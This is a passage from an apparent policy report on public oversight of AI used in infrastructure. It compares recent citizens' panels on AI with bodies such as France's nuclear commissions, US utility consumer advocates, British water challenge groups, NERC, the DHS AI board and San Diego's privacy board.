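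A member may need most of the first year to learn how the control room works, so a three-year term makes sense for the standing board. But it would mean asking people for 60 days, and in Switzerland fewer than 3 percent of letters asking for four days produced a volunteer. Long commitments also lose members as their circumstances change. The organisers of the long-running Manchester panel had to replace seven members partway through, using targeted market-research recruitment. A lottery is therefore better suited to the short panel that chooses *w*, while nomination or appointment is better suited to most seats on the standing board.

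Whoever trains the members can influence them. The main expert at the Swiss assembly came from the EPFL centre that organised and helped fund it. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. They also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among their examples. This does not prove undue influence, because people can change their minds for good reasons when they learn more. But a network company that trained its own monitors would raise the same doubt, so the board should choose its own teachers as well as technical adviser.

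Security vetting can make a carefully drawn board less representative. If a group makes up 10 percent of candidates and a third of its members fail or refuse vetting while everyone else passes, its share of eligible candidates falls to about 7 percent. The chance that a random board of 12 has no member from the group then rises from 28 to 42 percent. The company should have no part in vetting, and rejected candidates should be told why and be able to appeal. Panel members who see only the table of power cuts do not need vetting.

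Conflict-of-interest rules should exclude the operator's employees, major shareholders and contractors, and nominees from any group that relies on the operator's grants. Benefiting from a higher *w* should not disqualify residents of district A, since that interest is a reason to give them a seat.

Members also need the right to request particular documents, because a briefing pack contains only what the company chooses to include. The regulator could give the company two months to reply to members' recommendations, the same deadline the British government has for answering a parliamentary committee report such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The company should give reasons for each refusal and a date for each change it accepts. A yearly report on what became of the previous year's deliberations, as in California's AB 2103, would also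 be useful.

### Recent panels on AI

In late 2024 IPPOSI, an Irish organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, asked a citizens' jury whether Ireland should use more AI in healthcare. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes how organisers drew 24 jurors from 371 detailed applications, using census data to make the group diverse. To pass, a recommendation needed the support or tolerance of at least 80 percent of jurors, and 25 did. In February 2025 the jurors wrote to two ministers, asking for a statutory regulator for AI in healthcare and a national strategy by 2026, among other things.

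The Irish government published its AI for Care strategy in March 2026. eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report* says the strategy is grounded in the jury's recommendations, but the government's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy* mentions neither the jury nor a statutory regulator, and links the strategy to a commitment in the government's programme. The jury may have influenced the content, but there is little sign that it got the regulator it wanted. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* reports that the health service invited one juror to join its working group on implementing an AI framework, where he can keep asking questions after the jury has finished.

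A panel in Snohomish County, Washington, came closer to overseeing an operator because it considered how the county government should use AI. Forty residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a discussion in November 2026. The county can act on this advice directly, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

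The Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals, including an independent body to audit AI against ethical criteria. But a university centre organised the assembly, and no public authority had a duty to respond to the proposals. In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on sustainable digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

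California tried to reach many more people. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) set out two phases. First, anyone could sign up and suggest ideas about AI, and then a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would discuss them. Such a group will tend to miss retired people and those too ill to work, who may be the most vulnerable in a power cut. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use.

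The California Governor's Office (2026) promised that the results would inform all the work under a May executive order, and described the programme as giving every resident "a seat at the table". The programme is closer to a consultation, because someone who fills in an online form has no right to see a document or receive a reply. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared public comment exercises on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and found that policymakers in all three were failing to listen and respond to the comments.

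Panels do better when the body that commissions them intends to make a decision. Ireland's legislature commissioned the citizens' assemblies that led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. The same is true of expert advice. In 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

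More panels on AI may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025, as RTÉ reported, and repeated the call the following June (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly on AI and society. A network regulator could start with a narrower question, such as the value of *w*. The company can change that setting in an afternoon, and residents could use the next winter's power cuts to check whether it had done so.

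## What existing bodies with public members have achieved

Most citizens' panels on AI are too recent to have a track record, but other bodies have given users and residents a formal role for decades. The six below differ in who sits on them, what information members may see, their funding and staff, and whom they can force to answer. Only one dealt with AI in infrastructure, and it lasted nine months. The effects of these bodies are hard to isolate because members and companies tend to credit them with whatever later went well. The best evidence concerns American consumer advocates, because researchers could compare states with and without them.

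### France's nuclear commissions

Nearly every French nuclear site has a local information commission, which follows the site's safety and its effects on the surroundings and keeps residents informed. Elected officials hold at least 40 percent of the seats. Environmental groups, trade unions, and a group of experts and business representatives hold at least 10 percent each, according to the commissions' national association (ANCCLI, 2020). The operator and the safety regulator can attend and speak but not vote.

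The association told an Assemblée nationale hearing that about half of the 3,000 members are elected officials. This gives the commissions a good formal claim to speak for residents. But a nuclear plant is often the largest taxpayer in its area, so a mayor has reasons not to press it too hard. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CD275*, left-wing deputies proposed equal shares for four groups of members. A decree by the French government (2019) also provided for members from the neighbouring country at sites in border areas. This would suit electricity grids too, because a failure can cross a border in seconds.

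The operator and the regulator must give the commissions the documents they need, with exceptions for secrets, and members can visit the plant after a significant incident. The deputies Cordier, Cinieri and colleagues write in *Amendement n° CE182* that the commissions also run counter-analyses and take part in inspections. A commission can order its own studies, including radiation measurements and health surveys. The commission at Fessenheim, a plant on the Rhine that has since closed, hired scientists independent of the operator to examine the plant's ten-yearly safety review.

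Few commissions can afford to do this often. Laisney (2025), in *Financement des commissions locales d'informations*, told the government that the 35 commissions and their association share €1.3 million a year, or less than €37,000 per commission. The association's president says each commission needs €150,000. Laisney is an opposition deputy, but the complaint dates back to at least 2011, when a parliamentary question in the records of the Assemblée nationale gave the same target and an average budget of €20,000. The 2006 law on nuclear transparency provided for extra money from the tax on nuclear plants, but the regulator, ASN, noted in its report for 2017 that the government had never applied this provision.

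There is little evidence of results. ANCCLI (2017) credits its own 2005 white paper with getting the 2006 law to define the commissions' role clearly. The law did define it clearly, but the association is not a neutral judge of its own influence. There is no good measurement of whether plants with active commissions have become safer than others.

The power to order tests would work well for infrastructure AI. A similar commission for the disconnection adviser could have paid to compare the register of medical equipment with the health service's totals. At the invented prices used earlier, the average French commission's budget would buy one retest a year, or about a fifth of a full audit. The commission would also depend more on the operator than its French counterparts do, because anyone with a detector can measure radiation outside a plant's fence, while the adviser produces nothing that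 can be sampled outside the control room.

### Consumer advocates in the United States

Most American states pay a public office to argue for utility customers before the state commission that sets prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, counted 33 states that had created such an office by statute, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, when electricity prices were rising steeply. The governor or attorney general usually appoints the head. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million, often funded by a small charge on utility bills. The advocate receives everything a utility files in a price case, can call expert witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. The commission does not have to agree with the advocate, but it must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it prefers one position to another,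 or a court may overturn the decision.

Fremeth and colleagues examined 1,349 price cases involving 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. They looked mainly at the allowed return on equity, the profit rate that a commission lets a utility earn on its shareholders' money. A utility that expects strong opposition may put off asking for a price rise, so a simple comparison would miss part of the advocates' effect. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each utility was to have a price case in a given year and adjusted the returns accordingly.

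Both effects appeared. The chance of a price case in a given year was 14 percentage points lower in states with advocates, against an average of 28 percent. When there was a case, the commission allowed a return about 0.45 percentage points lower. For an average utility with $1.75 billion in equity, this comes to

0.0045 × $1.75 billion ≈ $7.9 million a year

or several times the cost of the advocate's office. It would take about $6 a year off a household's bill. The estimated effect was larger for utilities that dominated their state, reaching 0.59 points for a sole supplier.

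Fremeth and colleagues also found that advocates shifted costs from households to businesses, which saved the average household another $42 a year. They advise caution about this figure because it depends on only three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007. If it is right, most of what households gained came from other customers rather than shareholders, although advocates typically have a mandate to represent every class of customer. An advocate would therefore not be neutral on the adviser's penalty *w*, which also moves a burden from one group of customers to another.

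The 0.45 estimate is more secure, but it does not come from an experiment, and states that created an advocate may have become tougher on utilities in other ways at the same time. As a check, the researchers used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government, to predict which states would have an advocate. This raised the estimate to 0.83 points. The check is valid only if ombudsmen are linked to strict price regulation solely through advocates, which is doubtful. The researchers chose ombudsmen as a sign that a state favours consumers, and such a state might also appoint stricter commissioners.

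Illinois has another advocate besides its attorney general, the Citizens Utility Board (CUB), a non-profit organisation that the legislature created in 1983. It relies largely on contributions, and its members elect its directors. When the utility Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) sought an allowed return of 11 percent in 2006, CUB hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19 percent, and the commission chose 10.045 percent. CUB can plausibly claim some credit for the 0.145-point difference, though other parties also opposed ComEd. CUB's estimate that it has saved more than $20 billion since its founding is much harder to accept, because nobody knows what the commission would have decided without it.

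Strong rights before a regulator help an advocate less when the company can get the law changed, as ComEd later did. In 2011 the legislature passed a law that set the company's return by formula, which left an advocate little to argue about in later cases. In 2020 ComEd admitted that it had arranged jobs and payments for associates of the speaker of the Illinois House to influence him, and agreed to pay $200 million.

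The advocates' rights would apply to infrastructure AI with little change. When a network company asks to recover the adviser's cost through bills, the advocate could demand its error records and hire an engineer to challenge them. But Fremeth and colleagues measured prices, and their results do not show that advocates made service safer. Advocates are also busy. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that their work now extends from price cases to working groups, task forces and legislative hearings. An office of 12 people would have to drop other work to take on machine learning. NCEP (2022), a forum for state electricity officials, counted five states with no advocate.

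### Customer challenge groups in Britain

British regulators have tried involving customers' representatives in companies' planning. Every five years Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, reviews what each monopoly company may charge. For the 2014 and 2019 reviews it required each company to have a customer challenge group, which questioned the company's plan and reported on it. The groups typically had an independent chair and members from consumer bodies, charities, councils and local business. Ofgem, the energy regulator, adopted a similar arrangement for networks in the price controls that began in 2021, with a group at each company and a central one that reported to Ofgem. It kept company-level groups for the following round.

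Ofwat's *PR24 and beyond* (2020) dropped the requirement for these groups for the 2024 review. Ofwat wanted companies to be free to design arrangements that suited them. Several companies had found the old process onerous, and preparing papers for the groups had become a large task in its own right. Ofwat had also assessed companies' customer research itself in 2019 without relying on the groups' assurances, which meant much of that work had served little purpose. The consumer watchdog CCW was also asking whether the groups had had the intended impact.

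The change tested how much the groups depended on the rule. CCW's *Review of Independent Challenge Groups in the water sector* (2024), by the consultancy Indepen, found that all but one company chose to keep a group, and the exception appointed a single expert. Companies varied widely in what they let the groups do. Some gave them time, documents and a free choice of subjects, while others openly took the chance to reduce scrutiny. One company stopped dealing with its group after the group commented on the draft plan, and another refused to publish its group's report. One chair held back criticism for fear that the company would scrap the group. According to Utility Week's *Ofwat has 'enabled companies to limit scrutiny'*, only half of the companies showed their groups the final plan.

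The review contains only opinions about the groups' value. Just over half of the chairs thought their challenge had been very effective, and every company representative thought the group had improved the plan or the board's scrutiny of it. The examples concern customer research, help for vulnerable customers and the balance between investment and affordability. Both had reasons to be positive, since chairs were judging their own work and companies wanted Ofwat to believe they had listened. CCW did not ask Indepen to measure whether plans with strong groups led to lower bills or fewer leaks.

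A group that is close to a company can also end up taking the company's side. When Wessex Water appealed against Ofwat's decision on its prices, the Wessex Water Customer Challenge Group made a submission repeating its earlier finding that the company's plan reflected customers' wishes, within the limits of the law and affordability. That finding may well be right, but customers cannot tell from the submission whether the group had tested the plan rigorously or had simply come to like it.

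Such a group could help oversee AI because it sees proposals early and often. It could have asked about unregistered residents before the company bought the adviser. But the company decides how much the group sees. The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 requires the regulator to make rules for involving consumers in companies' decisions, though it does not bring back the old groups.

### NERC's trustees and customer sectors

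NERC's auditors check compliance with American grid standards. Federal law requires NERC to be independent of the grid's owners, operators and users, but also to give them fair representation in choosing its board. The trustees, apart from the chief executive, come from outside the industry, and a committee of members from 12 sectors elects them. Large and small electricity customers each have a sector, and staff from state consumer advocates have often held the seats for small customers. Customers ultimately pay for NERC's budget of more than $100 million a year through their bills, but their representatives usually rely on whatever time their own offices can spare.

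Customers also vote on standards, and here a seat can be worth much less than it appears. Under NERC's long-standing ballot rules, voters belong to ten segments, two of them for customers. A segment with at least ten voters counts as one full vote, divided according to how its members voted. A smaller segment counts for only a tenth of a vote per voter. Suppose five large customers and two small ones take part, and the other eight segments are full. The customers' share of the total is then

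(0.5 + 0.2) / (8 + 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 8 percent

and not the 20 percent that two segments out of ten would suggest. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass, so customers with 8 percent cannot block one by themselves.

The independent board has had a clearer effect than the customer seats. In 2024 the industry voted down drafts of a standard that would require solar farms, wind farms and batteries to stay connected during grid disturbances. FERC had set a deadline for new rules, so the trustees used a special power to order a technical conference and another ballot, and a revised version passed. This shows that outsiders on a board can challenge an industry vote, at least when there is a federal deadline. It doesn't show that customers had influence, and there is no comparable case in which their votes decided the outcome.

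If NERC extends its standards to AI, customers will already have a recognised way to take part. They would need enough organisations to fill the voting segments, and someone who understands the drafts.

### The Homeland Security Department's AI board

Only one of the six bodies was devoted to AI in infrastructure, and it had the most famous members and the least power. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which a presidential order had called for the previous October. Thirteen were heads of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, but no electricity or water utility had a seat. The other nine were a governor, a mayor, the president's science adviser, a Stanford computer scientist, and five people from civil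 rights and research organisations. Several of these nine could speak for the public in general, but no member specifically represented utility customers.

Critics objected that the companies selling AI would be advising the government on how to make it safe. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary who chose the members, replied that the board's mission was not business development. He also argued that developers, unlike a panel of outsiders, can change their products. That is a reason to include a few developers on the board, but it does not explain why company heads needed a majority, or why the companies that would run AI in control rooms had so few seats.

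The board could not demand documents or require a company to reply. Its main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024. The framework divides responsibility between cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommends that operators monitor how their AI performs, share the results with developers, and be open with the public about how they use it. These recommendations are sensible, and an auditor could turn some of them into criteria, but there is no public measure of how many operators followed them.

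The board ended about ten weeks later. President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, and the next day the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

None of the later federal efforts gives the people who depend on infrastructure a seat on a standing board. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where infrastructure companies would share information about threats to AI. NIST is writing its voluntary profile for infrastructure, and the White House accord concerns six developers.

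### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The city's sustainability department had proposed them to inform residents about traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began to use the footage to investigate crimes. Civil rights groups and technology experts then formed a coalition against the cameras, according to a *San Diego Union-Tribune* history reposted in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, belongs to that coalition. The city switched the system off in 2020.

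In November 2020, the San Diego City Council voted unanimously for a surveillance ordinance and a privacy board of volunteers (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*). The ordinance received final approval in 2022. A department that wants a surveillance technology must hold community meetings and write an impact report and a use policy. The board reviews these, the council decides, and the technology comes up for review every year (Wray, 2022, *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*).

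The board's advice on the police's next project made little difference for three years. Police wanted 500 new streetlight cameras with automated licence plate readers, AI software from Flock Safety that builds a searchable record of passing cars. In June 2023 the board recommended rejecting them because the police had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required (OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023)). The council approved the cameras that August. In November 2025 the board advised the council to stop using the readers until the police had made several changes. A council committee unanimously set this advice aside a week later, and in December the full council reauthorised the cameras and readers by votes of 6–2 and 5–3, ABC 10 News reported. The board voted against the readers again in April 2026, but in June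 a majority of the council voted to continue the contract.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board gave good advice, even though the council ignored it. In the board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the volunteers pointed out that nobody at the city appeared to be reading the audit reports that Flock supplied. One of those reports, a SOC 2 examination, had left out privacy, even though the system records where people drive. The board also asked for the total number of homicides, since the police had reported only that the readers helped with 11. The volunteers didn't need secret access or an engineering degree to make these points. An infrastructure board could look for the same kind of gap in the scope of a supplier's audit.

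The volunteers on San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board had too much to review and no paid city privacy staff to help them. More than 300 technologies needed a review, and the city council extended the deadline to September 2026, according to StateScoop. The board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026) record that it accepted 53 police technologies in a single vote at one evening meeting, expecting the police to follow its written recommendations.

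Some technology never reached the board. In December 2025 the police signed a contract for Flock Nova, a platform that combines data from several police systems. They considered it exempt from review because it only analyses data from technology the city had already approved. The board learned of the contract from a reporter, and its chair, Tim Blood, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "if something is exempt it never gets to us". The police said they had not used the platform and no longer planned to. An operator that decides which of its AI systems a board may review could avoid scrutiny in the same way.

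San Diego stopped using the plate readers in November 2026. By then, two council members who had supported them had changed their minds, one because residents feared that immigration agents would use the data. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued the city in September. Then news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. The council moved the yearly review forward from December and voted 7–0 to stop using them, according to a KPBS report in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). Officers lost access within a day.

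The board deserves only part of the credit. *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers* (Letoi, 2026) describes how an internal affairs report revealed the misuse, so the board's yearly reviews had not uncovered it. But the ordinance set a fixed time for the council to reconsider, and the board had already recorded the objections. Residents had also packed the board's meetings, and campaigners had used them to build support.

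The change of purpose seen with the streetlights could easily happen in a control room. The disconnection adviser uses smart-meter readings, which can show when a family is at home. A network company could buy the data to protect people during power cuts and later offer the data to the police or its own debt collectors. San Diego's rule that each technology needs an approved use policy would help, as long as the operator could not itself exempt the new use.

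### Which powers went with influence

| Body | Money and staff | Right to information | Who must respond | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French nuclear commissions** | Less than €37,000 a year on average | Documents from operator and regulator, and their own studies | Operator and regulator must supply information, but can reject advice | Members' own accounts |
| **US consumer advocates** | $1–2 million a year and 10–15 staff in 2009 | Everything the utility files in a price case | The commission must give reasons that a court can review | Measured: allowed returns about 0.45 points lower |
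| **Water challenge groups, 2024 review** | Whatever the company provides | Whatever the company provides | The company's board should listen, but faces no firm rule | Opinions of chairs and companies |
| **NERC's customer sectors** | Whatever their own offices can spare | The same draft standards as other voters | Customers have votes, but too few to block a standard | None traced to customers' votes |
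| **Homeland Security's AI board** | Department staff | Whatever members and the department shared | Nobody | A voluntary framework |
| **San Diego's privacy board** | Volunteers, with no paid privacy staff at the city | Impact reports, use policies and yearly reports | The council must vote, but can ignore the advice | Council overrode it for three years, then ended the programme after a scandal |

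Of these bodies, only the consumer advocates have both a measured effect and the power to make a decision-maker justify itself in court, even though they have no vote on the commission. NERC's customers can vote, but with few visible results. A seat on the deciding body therefore seems to matter less than the right to give it evidence and get a reasoned answer. Six cases cannot prove this, particularly since price decisions produce numbers that researchers can compare and safety decisions mostly do not. The French commissions, for example, may have prevented accidents, but there is no way to count them.

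Oversight bodies need money to make full use of the information they can get. A French commission has better access to a nuclear plant than most advocates have to a control room, but it can seldom pay anyone to use that access. San Diego's volunteers found a gap in an audit report by reading it, which cost nothing, but they could not have tested the software. An infrastructure board with the same rights would probably be good at spotting subjects that an audit left out and bad at finding errors in the load estimates, unless it had a budget for its own tests.

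The Homeland Security board, San Diego's board and the water groups could only advise, and the effect of their advice depended on whether the recipient already wanted it. The water groups gave useful criticism to companies that welcomed it. San Diego's council acted once it had become politically riskier to ignore the objections. San Diego's board still had an advantage over the other two, because elected officials had to take a public position on the same question in a vote every year.

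Bodies with a basis in law have also lasted longer. The acting head of a department could dismiss the federal AI board in a day, and a water company could stop inviting its challenge group. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its consumer advocate, and several had strengthened theirs. These offices may have lasted partly because they are popular, since legislatures create them where voters want them. But their permanence also lets an advocate oppose a utility in one case and expect to take part in the next.
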